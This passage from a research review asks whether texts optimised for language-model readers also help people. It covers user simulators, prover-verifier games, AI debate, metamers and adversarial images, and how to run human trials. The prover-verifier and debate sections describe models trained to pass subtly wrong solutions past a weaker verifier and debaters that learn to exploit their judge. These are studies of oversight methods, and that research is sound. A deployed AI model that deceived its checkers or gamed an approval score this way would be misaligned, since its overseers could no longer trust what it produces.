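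Simulators also state their problem more completely than people do. In the τ-bench conversations, 29.0% of people's messages were short, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. A real customer might write only that she needs help with a return, while a simulator would also give her full name, email address and order number. An agent talking to the simulator doesn't have to work out what is missing, just as a model that receives the whole medical scenario doesn't have to ask where the pain is.

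People also misread things. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. The customer alone was at fault in 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators, while the agent alone was at fault in 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively. The people at fault had misunderstood their instructions or followed only part of them. Kuric and colleagues saw people click on labels that resembled the right one but meant something else, while the model's simulated participants mostly didn't. An agent or a note improved on simulated failures may therefore get better at handling the wrong problems.

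Finally, real people lose patience. Some participants in the click studies wrote that they had given up. In Huang's conversations, real users left more often after a challenge, while simulators rarely used the option not to reply. Real users also changed the subject in 6% to 10% of cases and simulators never did, though Huang thinks his prompt may have caused this difference. A simulated student will read the study note to the end however long it is, so we can't tell from its success whether a real student would finish the note.

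These explanations fit the differences, but most of the evidence is observational. Nobody has added ignorance, vagueness and impatience to a simulator one at a time and measured how much each narrows the gap.

### Where simulation tracks people

How closely simulated users match real ones varies widely with what the simulator has to reproduce. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Behaviors?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws 30 tests from 15 published studies of how people think about and protect their personal data. In one of the studies, people disclosed more about themselves on a casual-looking website than on a formal one. Twelve models had average scores of 50 to 64 out of 100, and newer or larger models were not reliably better.

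On the 11 tests of behaviour, a simulator that shows no effect scores 50, so an average in the fifties can mean very little. But some set-ups scored above 95 on individual tests, for instance when the prompt told the model to weigh costs and benefits with limited attention, as people do. The original studies are well known, and their results may have been in the models' training data. If so, simulating people's responses to a new text would be harder.

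Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *KnowSim*, went further than prompting and kept a separate record of what the simulated user knows. For each question, a model lists the concepts needed to understand the answer and which of them depend on others. The user is unaware of each concept, struggles with it, partly understands it or knows it well. After every message from the assistant, fixed rules update this record:

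1. A concept that the assistant explains well moves up one step. If the assistant only mentions it, the user becomes aware of it but makes no further progress.
2. A concept can't rise beyond a limit set by how well the user knows the concepts it depends on.
3. If a message contains too much that is new, the user absorbs less of it.

For the study note, the record might list sampling as something a student has to understand before she can understand a confidence interval. A dense paragraph that assumed she already understood sampling would then help her little, even though the model simulating her could follow it.

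To test whether a user simulator could predict which assistant people would do better with, Lee and colleagues collected 705 conversations in which people used different assistants to work on competition mathematics or questions from professional fields. They compared the assistants in pairs, separately for novices, intermediate users and advanced users. Where people's results differed noticeably, they checked whether the same assistant came out ahead with the simulator. It did in 27 of 37 comparisons for mathematics (73%) and 26 of 35 for the professional questions (74%), where guessing would give 50%.

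For novices, the simulator was right in all 13 mathematics comparisons and in 10 of the 12 comparisons on the professional questions. This is encouraging for a note aimed at first-year students. For other users, it was right in only 14 of the 24 mathematics comparisons, and for intermediate users it did no better than chance. Lee and colleagues suggest that people who know more judge a conversation by things other than what they learn from it.

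Most of these comparisons use people's ratings, but for mathematics some also use tests that people took before and after the conversation. The simulator picked the assistant that taught people more in 75% of the comparisons based on tests. This is some of the most direct evidence that a simulated reader can predict learning, at least over a single session, but it rests on only part of the 37 comparisons.

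It is less clear how much the record of knowledge contributed. KnowSim could be compared with the simpler simulators only on ratings of conversation quality, where it agreed with people in 17 of 22 comparisons (77%). A simulator with a fixed profile and no updating agreed in 16 (73%).

The method can also favor features that models rate highly but people don't need, because a model decides whether the assistant has explained a concept well. The simulation's rules also prevent a user from forgetting a concept during the session, whereas a student might easily forget one between the first page of a note and the second.

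## Solutions trained to be checked by a small model

Lee and colleagues used KnowSim's simulated users to compare existing assistants. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI instead trained a large language model to write for a smaller one, then tested the results on people. The large model, the *prover*, wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the small model, the *verifier*, scored how likely each solution was to be right. The researchers hoped that solutions a small model could check would also be legible to people, meaning that people could follow them and spot any mistakes.

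### How the training works

The problems came from GSM, a collection of school word problems with known answers, and from 100,000 similar problems that ChatGPT had written. Both models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had trained briefly on mathematical text, including solutions by people. In the main experiment, pretraining the verifier had taken about a thousandth of the computing power that pretraining the prover had. The training runs in rounds:

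1. The researchers collect equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the prover.
2. They train the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones. If V is the score, training increases log σ(V(right) − V(wrong)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns the difference in scores into a probability.
3. The prover writes solutions to a separate set of problems in one of two roles. In the *helpful* role, it gets a reward for right solutions with high scores. In the *sneaky* role, it gets a reward for wrong solutions with high scores.
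4. Solutions from both roles go into the verifier's training data for the next round, which starts again from the original versions of both models.

Because of the fourth step, a trick that gets wrong solutions past one verifier soon stops working. The next verifier trains on examples of that trick, so the sneaky prover needs a less obvious one.

The table shows the rewards for four solutions to one problem, with invented scores. The researchers first subtract the average score, which here is 0.5.

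| Solution | Score | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Right | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the third row, the solution is right but scores below average, so it gets a penalty even in the helpful role. The solution therefore has to be right, and a much weaker model also has to rate it as right.

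Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions came to differ in style, so the verifier could distinguish them without checking the mathematics. The reward in the table had the same problem at first. At the end of the first round, a very small classifier could identify almost perfectly which role had produced a solution, but by the last round its accuracy was close to chance.

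The wrong solutions became subtler over the rounds. An early one, about a lemonade stall, includes speculation about the meaning of the word "lemonade". In a later one, two flatmates need paint for 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. The only error is that 1,150/400 is given as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three.

### What people could check

In the main human test, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right, without a calculator or scratch paper. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions from different stages of training, and wasn't told whether their judgments were correct. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance, and report 15,983 judgments.

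Some of the solutions came from a prover trained only to reach the right answer, with no verifier. Its solutions grew longer as training went on, because it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible. The contractors took longer to judge them and were less accurate. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made "nearly twice as many errors" on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Accuracy fell most on problems that the prover could not solve reliably.

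Part of that decline may come from the scoring. The paper counts a solution as right if its final answer is right, but contractors had instructions to judge the whole solution. A contractor who rejected an unintelligible solution with the right final answer was probably marked wrong.

With the helpful prover, the contractors' accuracy rose over the rounds and they needed less time. By the end, they could check its solutions only about as well as those from the model before any of this training, but much better than those from the prover trained only on correctness. The method let the prover get better at mathematics without making its solutions harder to check.

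This lowered accuracy, a loss the researchers call a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, while the prover trained only on correctness solved about 80%. OpenAI reports that the helpful prover improved half as much as the prover trained only on correctness.

The result also comes from a single, fairly easy collection of problems with standardised solutions. The contractors presumably knew enough arithmetic to solve most of them with more time. But a first-year student reading a note on confidence intervals may be unable to check any of it, because the subject is new to her.

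### Training on the verifier's approval alone

The developer of the study note rewards whatever raises model A's score. Kirchner and colleagues tested a version of their training that comes closer to this. The prover had no roles, and its reward was the verifier's score, whether or not the solution was right. They call this *goodharting*, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

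The verifiers still trained on known answers between rounds and generally became more robust. In later rounds, the prover needed more training before it found high-scoring solutions that were mostly wrong. However, people's accuracy did not change significantly over the three rounds that the researchers tested. A reader model can therefore become harder to mislead without the text becoming easier for people to check.

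The human evidence for this is weak. It comes from a pilot study with ten contractors. They had a minute for each solution and judged the rounds in order over a month. Practice could have raised their accuracy in later rounds, and fatigue could have lowered it. With so few people, the test could also have missed a real improvement. The main test used more people, a shorter time limit and a mixed order, so the two results are not directly comparable. Kirchner and colleagues conclude only that they lack evidence that this version improves legibility to people.

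The paper's claim about sneaky solutions depends on the same pilot. Contractors caught fewer of the mistakes in solutions from later rounds, which the researchers take as a sign that what misleads a small model also misleads people. This is plausible because the examples do become subtler, but tired contractors would also have caught fewer of the mistakes.

### How small the verifier should be

Training behaved similarly with verifiers that had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute, but became unstable with a verifier that had a ten-thousandth. One solution from training with that verifier begins with repeated promises to define "useful concepts" and ends with a sum of money as the answer to a question about someone's age.

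When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were often right but hard for people to check, and the verifier didn't become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the sneaky prover can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes when the two models are very similar. They acknowledge that they may have chosen poor training settings for the largest and smallest verifiers. The human data for the equal-sized verifier come from the flawed pilot.

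If the pattern is real, it gives the developer another reason not to choose the most capable reader model. A strong model can follow a solution that skips steps or digresses, while a weaker one may need every step written out, as many people do. But a model can also be too weak to judge the text, and the experiment doesn't show how weak is too weak for a note on statistics.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

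The prover in these experiments had to solve the problem and write a checkable solution at the same time. Kim and Lee separate the two jobs. They first train a *solver* only to get answers right, then train a *translator* to rewrite its solutions so that a smaller model can check them. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, even if it is wrong. A sneaky translator receives the right answer so that it can avoid giving it, and writes convincing solutions that end in a wrong answer.

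The solver and translator were versions of Llama-2-7B, and the verifier was the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. The table shows the percentage of 1,024 new school math problems each system answered correctly.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B before training | 9.6 |
| Solver trained on correctness | 57.0 |
| Solver and translator | 56.9 |
| Single prover, in the style of Kirchner and colleagues | 22.3 |

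The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation reduced accuracy very little. Kim and Lee mention that the single prover may also have done unusually badly because it had no room to reason before writing its solution, whereas the translator started from one that the solver had already worked out.

The translated solutions became shorter and more structured over the two rounds. The experiment shows that accuracy and checkability by a small model need not conflict, but because no people tried to check the translations, it doesn't show that they are easier for people to check than the originals. Kim and Lee leave human evaluation to future work.

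### Debates in front of models and people

Another line of research also uses model readers to choose texts that people then judge, but gives the reader two opposing texts. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not see, choosing between the right answer and a tempting wrong one. In a *debate*, two copies of a model that could see the story each argued for a different answer over three rounds. In a *consultancy*, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The debaters and consultants could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotes were genuine.

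| Help for the judge | Models' accuracy | Gain | People's accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | – | 60% | – |
| Consultancy | 54% | +6 | 78% | +18 |
| Debate | 76% | +28 | 88% | +28 |

Debate helped models and people equally, and both did better with debate than with a consultant. But consultancy helped people three times as much as it helped models. The human figures come from 953 judgments. The researchers selected the human judges from 30 recruits for agreeing with the others and explaining their judgments well, so the group was probably more careful than average.

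Khan and colleagues also optimised the arguments for persuasiveness. The model wrote up to 32 versions of an argument, and GPT-4-Turbo, which could not see the story, picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. In a tournament among 20 debaters, model judges chose the right answer more often when the debaters were more persuasive, including judge models that had not helped to select the arguments. More persuasive consultants, however, lowered the judges' accuracy. Selection made consultants relatively more persuasive when they argued for the wrong answer.

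The test compared debate with consultancy, not optimised arguments with ordinary ones, so it doesn't show that optimising arguments for model judges makes them better for people. The people in the test read optimised arguments, each picked from 16 versions, and those arguments helped them. But they might also have reached 88% with the first version of each argument.

### Later debates with human judges

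Two later experiments also compared debate with consultancy for human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views of the disease and half were sceptical. GPT-4o argued from reference sources, and the judges could question it. Debate and consultancy each had 448 sessions. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments before and after the sessions.

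| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Its advantage over consultancy came mostly from people with mainstream views, whom a wrong consultant often talked out of a correct judgment. Consultancy also helped the sceptics, and the difference between the two methods' final results in that group was not statistically significant.

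GPT-4o's arguments had not been optimised against model judges, so the experiment tests the debate format rather than the effect of that optimisation. With debate, model judges reached 69.8% accuracy, almost the same as people. Giving the models profiles of people with particular backgrounds and beliefs raised their accuracy to 78.5%, so this way of simulating human judges moved the results further from those of real people.

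In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference between people and models. Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The table shows how debate affected several model judges that were not told what to believe.

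| Model judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant, and they went in opposite directions. A developer who used Gemma to decide whether debates help readers would have abandoned a format that seems to help people.

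The human result is not very secure. Judging from the percentages, the debate group appears to have had 92 people and the consultancy group 80. The debate group's initial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement could come from people who had guessed wrongly and then guessed again. Afterwards, the two groups' accuracy differed by about 9 percentage points, with a standard error of nearly 8.

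Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information the judge lacks. The models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had little room to improve. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, neither the models nor the people had read the story.

### What may explain the successes

Kirchner and colleagues used known correct answers both to train the verifier and to set the prover's reward. In another version, they rewarded the prover only for the verifier's approval. This removed correct answers from the prover's reward, but it also removed the two roles, so the comparison can't show which change mattered. Khan and colleagues selected arguments without using correct answers, and model judges still became more accurate, but nobody tested how that selection affected people.

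The researchers tested the effect of *an opponent* most directly. In all three debate experiments, people who read an opponent's replies had higher final accuracy than people who did not. In Khan and colleagues' test, the difference was statistically significant, including when judges only read a finished transcript. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) fits this result. When people with little confidence in their answer talked with a single model, it persuaded them of false claims as easily as true ones.

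That doesn't explain the prover-verifier result. The contractors saw one solution at a time, with nobody to point out its mistakes, and the opponent was present only during training. An opponent also doesn't prevent every shared quirk or exploit. Carro and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which training debaters against a judge that was a weaker model improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

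A verifier weaker than the prover may force the prover to spell out its steps. Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier's size, but they judged the effect on legibility mostly by reading examples. Their only other evidence of this effect was the pilot's results for an equal-sized verifier. In Khan and colleagues' main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo was both debater and judge, and the judge was weaker only because it did not have the story.

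*Text close to what people write* is the least tested of the four. The prover started from a model trained on human-written solutions, and every version of the training included a small penalty for drifting from that model. The penalty can't be enough on its own, because the version trained only on correctness also had it and still became unintelligible. When the researchers started from a model without the extra mathematical training, the prover and verifier developed in much the same way, but no people judged the solutions. In the debates, genuine quotes gave judges human-written text to rely on. Model judges did worse without quotes and better with quotes alone, but Khan and colleagues didn't test this with human judges.

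The developer could adapt this training by having a program plant mistakes in copies of her note. She would keep the rewrites in which a small model, given only the note, catches the planted mistakes without rejecting correct statements. This would reward a note for being easy to check, which scoring by exam answers does not. In Roytburg and colleagues' experiments, traces with high transfer utility were not reliably easier for small models to check. But the contractors judged finished solutions and did not have to solve problems themselves afterwards, so their results are weak evidence of whether a note that is easy to check would also help a student in an exam.

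## Images and sounds: when recognition by other networks predicted recognition by people

Few of the language experiments tested a large set of optimised texts on both other models and people. Vision and hearing researchers have done this with optimised images and sounds, using neural networks that name the object in a picture or the word in a recording. In one large comparison, how well other networks recognised the images and sounds was a good predictor of how well people did.

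### How to make a metamer

Two stimuli are *metamers* for an observer if they differ physically but produce the same response in that observer. A mixture of red and green light, for example, can look the same to people as pure yellow light. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks. A network processes a picture or sound in successive stages, and each stage produces a set of numbers called *activations*. The researchers worked as follows:

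1. They gave the network a natural image or sound and recorded its activations, A, at one chosen stage.
2. They gave it random noise and recorded the activations, A′, at the same stage.
3. They changed the noise slightly, in the direction that most reduced ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, which is the difference between the two sets of activations relative to the size of the original set.
4. They repeated this for 24,000 steps without changing the network's weights.

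Like metamer generation, prompt optimisation holds the weights fixed and changes the input. The researchers kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the original and its activations matched the original's far more closely than those of randomly paired natural stimuli matched each other.

Early stages discard little of the input, so a metamer made for an early stage looks or sounds much like the original. A late stage may keep only the information used to label an image "dog". The search can then end at any image that produces the same activations as the original at that stage, whether or not people see a dog in it.

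### What people and other networks recognised

People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose one of 16 categories, such as bear, clock or truck. In the sound experiments, participants heard two seconds of speech and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 possibilities. Most experiments had about 20 participants, and nobody received both a natural stimulus and its metamer.

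People's accuracy fell with each later stage and was close to chance for the final stages, where many metamers looked or sounded like noise. The network that each metamer was made for still recognised it as well as the original. All ten vision networks with ordinary training showed this pattern, including the two that ranked highest at the time on a test of how well networks predict brain activity. Networks trained without labelled examples showed it too.

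The researchers then gave each network's metamers to the other networks for the same sense, using 29 vision networks and 17 hearing networks. For metamers from each stage of each network, they compared the other networks' average accuracy with people's. Both rank correlations were high (0.86 and 0.94). The table compares this measure with two others that might have predicted people's accuracy.

| Possible predictor | What the comparison covers | Rank correlation with people's accuracy |
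|---|---|---|
| Recognition by other networks | 219 stages of vision networks and 144 of hearing networks | 0.86 and 0.94 |
| Similarity to activity in four visual areas of the brain | 26 vision networks, one stage each per area | 0.10 to 0.45 |
| Resistance to small misleading changes | 26 vision networks, last stage only | 0.73 |
| The same, among networks trained to resist such changes | 25 vision networks, last stage only | 0.31 |

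The 0.73 comes mostly from the difference between networks with and without that special training. Recognition by other networks was therefore the best of these predictors, although the comparison favours it by covering every stage.

The wide range of stages could by itself produce a high correlation. If all observers found the same half of the stages easy and the other half hard, the rank correlation would be about 0.75 even if the order within each half were random. With three equal groups instead of two, it would be about 0.89. The result is strong evidence that other networks can separate recognisable stimuli from unrecognisable ones, but weaker evidence that they can rank stimuli of similar quality, which is what the developer needs to know to choose between two readable notes.

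### Quirks of one network and quirks of all

Whether other networks can stand in for people depends on what a metamer has in common with the original:

| What the metamer preserves | Source network | Other networks | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that networks and people both use | Recognises it | Recognise it | Recognise it |
| Only a quirk of the source network | Recognises it | Fail | Fail |
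| Only a quirk of all the networks | Recognises it | Recognise it | Fail |

As with texts, testing on other networks can reveal a quirk of one network but not a quirk that all of them share. If shared quirks had been common here, other networks would have recognised many metamers that people didn't, and the correlations would probably have been lower. So the chance of a shared quirk, *c* in the earlier calculation, seems to have been low for these stimuli.

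Feather and colleagues point out that many networks can fit the same training data, and that training produces just one of them. Two networks can therefore agree on ordinary photographs but respond differently to images unlike any in their training data. A search that starts from noise is likely to find such images.

Further evidence comes from *adversarial training*, in which a network learns from images containing small changes designed to mislead it. Both people and other networks recognised metamers from networks trained this way more often. The researchers infer that the training removed some quirks specific to each network, because merely replacing them with different quirks would not have helped other networks. But people still recognised late-stage metamers from every network tested less well than natural stimuli, so some mismatch remained.

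*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) describes a search that switches between several networks every few steps to avoid the quirks of any one. Late-stage metamers made for single networks were again unrecognisable, but those made for several networks at once could look natural and recognisable. The developer could also optimise her note for models A, B and C together. She would then need new models to test transfer, and quirks shared by all models could remain.

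Whether other networks recognise an image also depends on the search that produced it. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), other networks were again poor at recognising late-stage metamers from ordinary vision networks. The paper also used a gradient-free search for images that the same networks would treat as equivalent to an original. These images differed more from the originals than the metamers did, yet other networks recognised them far more often. *MAME* proposes using people's feedback in the search for metamers.

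### Altered photographs

Other researchers start from a photograph, rather than the noise used for metamers, and change it just enough to mislead networks. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs so that ten networks would, for example, mistake a cat for a dog. No pixel changed by more than 32 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Two networks not used to make these changes gave the intended wrong answer 57% to 89% of the time.

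The researchers then showed the photographs to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by flashing patterns. People made more mistakes than when the same alteration was added upside down. The upside-down version added just as much noise but hardly affected the test networks, so the extra mistakes were not simply due to a noisier picture. In another test, neither of the available answers was right. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered to make the networks classify it as a dog, and have to answer "cat" or "dog". They chose the intended answer more often than chance. People with unlimited time generally still recognised the object correctly.

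In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), many of whom had worked on the 2018 experiment, removed the time limit and made the changes much smaller. People saw two altered versions of one photograph and chose, for instance, the more cat-like one, even if the photograph showed an omelette. The table gives the results as 95% confidence intervals. The figure for the 2018 experiment comes from the 2023 paper's reanalysis of its data.

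| Comparison | People | Viewing time | Largest pixel change | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading change or the same change upside down | 38 | About 63 ms | 32 | 4 to 9 points more errors |
| Photograph of a cat made more or less cat-like | 389 | Unlimited | 2 to 16 | Expected choice 53% to 55% of the time |
| Change towards another category or the same change mirrored | 396 | Unlimited | 2 to 16 | Expected choice 55% to 57% of the time |
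| Changes towards two different categories | 389 | Unlimited | 2 to 16 | Expected choice 55% to 57% of the time |

Guessing would give 50% in the last three rows. The second row also covers dogs, birds and bottles.

People's choices moved in the same direction as the networks', but much less. When images were changed towards two different categories, by at most 2 per pixel, people made the expected choice 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A network that had not been used to make the changes did so 85.3% of the time. If the study note's benefit to students were as small relative to its benefit to model B, model B's six extra correct answers would correspond to fewer than one for the students. There is no reason to expect exactly that ratio for texts, but a text whose benefit transfers to people can still help them too little to matter.

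A network's response to a particular pair of images was also a poor guide to people's response to that pair, with correlations of 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments without a time limit. The true relation is probably stronger, because some of this weakness is noise. Judging from the published counts, only about 24 people judged each pair, so chance alone would typically shift a pair's result by about 10 percentage points, which is more than the average effect.

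Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the effect to subtle statistical patterns in natural images that affect both networks and people. They found the effect with two very different kinds of network, so it doesn't seem to depend on a design that resembles the brain. These patterns correspond to the first row of the table of quirks, though people respond to them far more weakly than networks do.

Agreement between networks does not always extend to people, even in vision. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess how networks would label misleading images, including some that looked like television static, and the guesses reliably agreed with the networks. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that this agreement was weak and depended on which images and answer options people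 were given. Even when several networks confidently gave an image the same label, people seldom chose it. These images seem to rely on quirks that several networks share.

### Whether the result applies to language models

None of these experiments used language models, so applying their results to the study note is an argument by analogy. Some of the evidence from language models fits the analogy well. Optimised chess prompts often failed on other models, as did many of the irrelevant instructions that raised one model's scores. In those cases, testing a text on a second model could show that it had worked only because of a quirk of the first.

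Evidence from language models fits this pattern poorly. Many models can use BabelTele, but it lowered students' accuracy, and models from different companies preferred GPT-4's product descriptions when people did not. Developers also train language models in similar ways, which makes quirks shared by all the models more likely than they seem to have been among the vision networks.

Similar training data may not be enough to cause such quirks. The first five vision networks that Feather and colleagues tested had all trained on the same collection of photographs, ImageNet, but people couldn't recognise their late-stage metamers. Other networks generally couldn't recognise the metamers from one of the five, ResNet50, either. The vision results would be more encouraging for the developer if language models had only overlapping training data in common.

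A shared component may matter more. All the hearing networks begin with the same fixed simulation of the inner ear. Metamers from an ordinary hearing network transferred to other networks better than those from a comparable vision network, and the researchers suggest that this shared first stage may be the reason. They did not test this by removing the stage. People may share some of the resulting quirks, since the stage imitates the human ear. Language models also all share exact recall of a whole prompt, but people don't have it.

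The metamer search also differs from the developer's program in that it could adjust every pixel or sound sample using the network's own gradients, which gave it many ways to exploit that network's peculiarities. The developer's program makes a few hundred rewrites in ordinary English and gets back only a score. It may find fewer quirks specific to one model, in which case quirks shared between models could make up more of those it does find. Nobody can infer the proportions from images, and an ordinary rewrite may also contain fewer quirks of either kind.

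Finally, the people in these experiments had to recognise a familiar object or word. They already knew what a dog looked like, so the image only had to preserve enough of the dog for them to recognise it. Students reading a note on confidence intervals have to learn something new. Other models could therefore predict whether people recognise an image or sound, yet predict poorly whether a text teaches them anything.

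## Testing a model-optimised text on people

To fill in the last row of her table, the developer has to give the notes to students. Most of the work is deciding beforehand what to measure, what to compare the rewritten note with, and how many students and notes to include.

### Choosing an outcome

The models' scores measure success with the note available, so the developer needs the same measure for students to compare the two. But the students will sit their exam without the note, so the number of questions they can answer without it a week later matters more to them. She can get both results from the same students by giving them ten questions to answer with the note and ten different ones to answer without it the following week. Students who struggled may not come back for the second test, so she should report how many dropped out with each version.

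She could also have students read the note and then look for planted mistakes in worked examples, much as Kirchner and colleagues' contractors judged solutions. She would have to count both the mistakes they catch and the correct statements they reject, because a student who marks everything as wrong catches every mistake.

Reading time is easy to record but hard to interpret. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compares predicted reading times for human-written texts and models' rewrites of them. The rewrites were predicted to take slightly less time in total (115.6 seconds against 117.1), but they were about 3% shorter, and the predicted time per word was slightly higher. If the developer uses reading time as the outcome, she should match the notes for length and report accuracy as well, because students who give up finish quickly.

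*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against outcomes that are easy to score but miss the ability in question. For the study note, the best main outcome is whether people succeed a week later. Their success with the note in view is the outcome to compare with the models' results.

### Choosing a comparison

A gain means something different with each comparison:

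| Students with the rewritten note do better than students with | What the developer can conclude |
|---|---|
| No note | Reading the note is better than reading nothing |
| The teacher's original note | The rewriting improved the note |
| A version by the teacher of the same length as the rewritten note | The improvement doesn't come from length alone |
| A new note by an expert | The program did better than this expert |

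Almost any competent note would pass the first test. If the developer can test only two groups, she should compare the rewritten note with the teacher's original, since the program was supposed to improve on it.

*Translating Legalese* (2023) compared legal professionals' summaries of US Supreme Court decisions with summaries that GPT-4 had written for the reading level of a 12-year-old. Each of 120 people read summaries of five decisions from a pool of 15, with the type of summary chosen at random for each decision. They then answered questions about the decision and rated the summary.

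### Randomising and planning the analysis

Each student should get a version at random, because if students choose, the keener ones may all pick the longer note. Nobody should read both versions of the same note, because whatever a student learns from one will help her with the other. But she can read the teacher's version on one topic and the rewritten version on another, which keeps some of the differences between students out of the comparison.

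*Principles and Guidelines* also lists unsanctioned use of AI by the comparison group as a threat. A student who asks a chatbot to explain the teacher's note is no longer testing the note itself. Supervising the test would prevent this.

The questions have to be new, as in the earlier test with model A. Someone who has seen neither version should write them, since a question that borrows one version's wording gives that version's readers an advantage. If the developer has 100 questions and each student gets a random ten, the result won't depend on ten particular questions.

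Before the trial, she should write down the main outcome, the statistical test and the rules for excluding people. If she tries four unrelated outcomes and reports whichever reaches the 5% level, a useless note has a 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. Exclusion rules leave her just as much room for choice. For *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) collected 1,750 responses, of which 1,346 were complete and only 459 passed strict checks on attention and speed. She should check attention before students read the note, because a confusing note could make them fail a later check and be excluded.

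### How many students

*Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated*, a paper on perception research, defines the *power* of an experiment as the probability that it will give a statistically significant result when there is a true effect of a known size. Researchers often aim for 80%.

On 100 new questions in the earlier example, model A got 56 right with the teacher's note and 62 with the rewritten one. Suppose students get 60% of new questions right with the teacher's note, and the developer wants to be able to detect a gain as large as A's, to 66%. If all answers were independent, each group would need

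*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

answers, where *p*₁ is 0.60 and *p*₂ is 0.66. A difference has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, and the extra 0.84 gives an 80% chance of getting that far. The square brackets contain the variance of a single answer in each group, added together. The result is

7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2244) / 0.0036 ≈ 1,010.

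But the answers aren't independent, because a student who is good at statistics will get most of her questions right with either note. As with models whose errors are correlated, the number of answers has to grow by a factor of 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *k* is now the number of questions per person and *r* the correlation between two answers by the same person. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so each group needs about 2,830 answers, or 283 people.

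The assumed correlation of 0.2 is plausible, because the margin of error that Guidroz and colleagues report for their trial of simplified texts implies a correlation of roughly 0.15.

| Rise to detect | Independent answers per group | People per group, ten questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 63% | 4,120 | 1,154 |
| 60% to 66% | 1,010 | 283 |
| 60% to 72% | 240 | 67 |

Detecting a rise half as large would take roughly four times as many people. Asking each person more questions helps only a little. With 20 questions per person, each group would still need 242 people, and no number of questions would bring this below 202 (1,010 × 0.2).

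*Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter significance threshold for new causal claims, 0.5% instead of 5%, which would raise the number of people needed from 283 to about 480. The developer should also recruit more people than she needs, because some will fail attention checks. In He-Yueya and colleagues' evaluation of algebra worksheets, 39 of 95 teachers did. At that rate, she would have to recruit about 480 people to keep the 283 needed at the 5% threshold.

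### Why more people can't make up for few texts

With 283 students in each group, the developer can find out whether this rewritten note is better than this teacher's note, but not whether her program generally improves notes. She has tested only one note from the program, and the next one might be worse than the teacher's.

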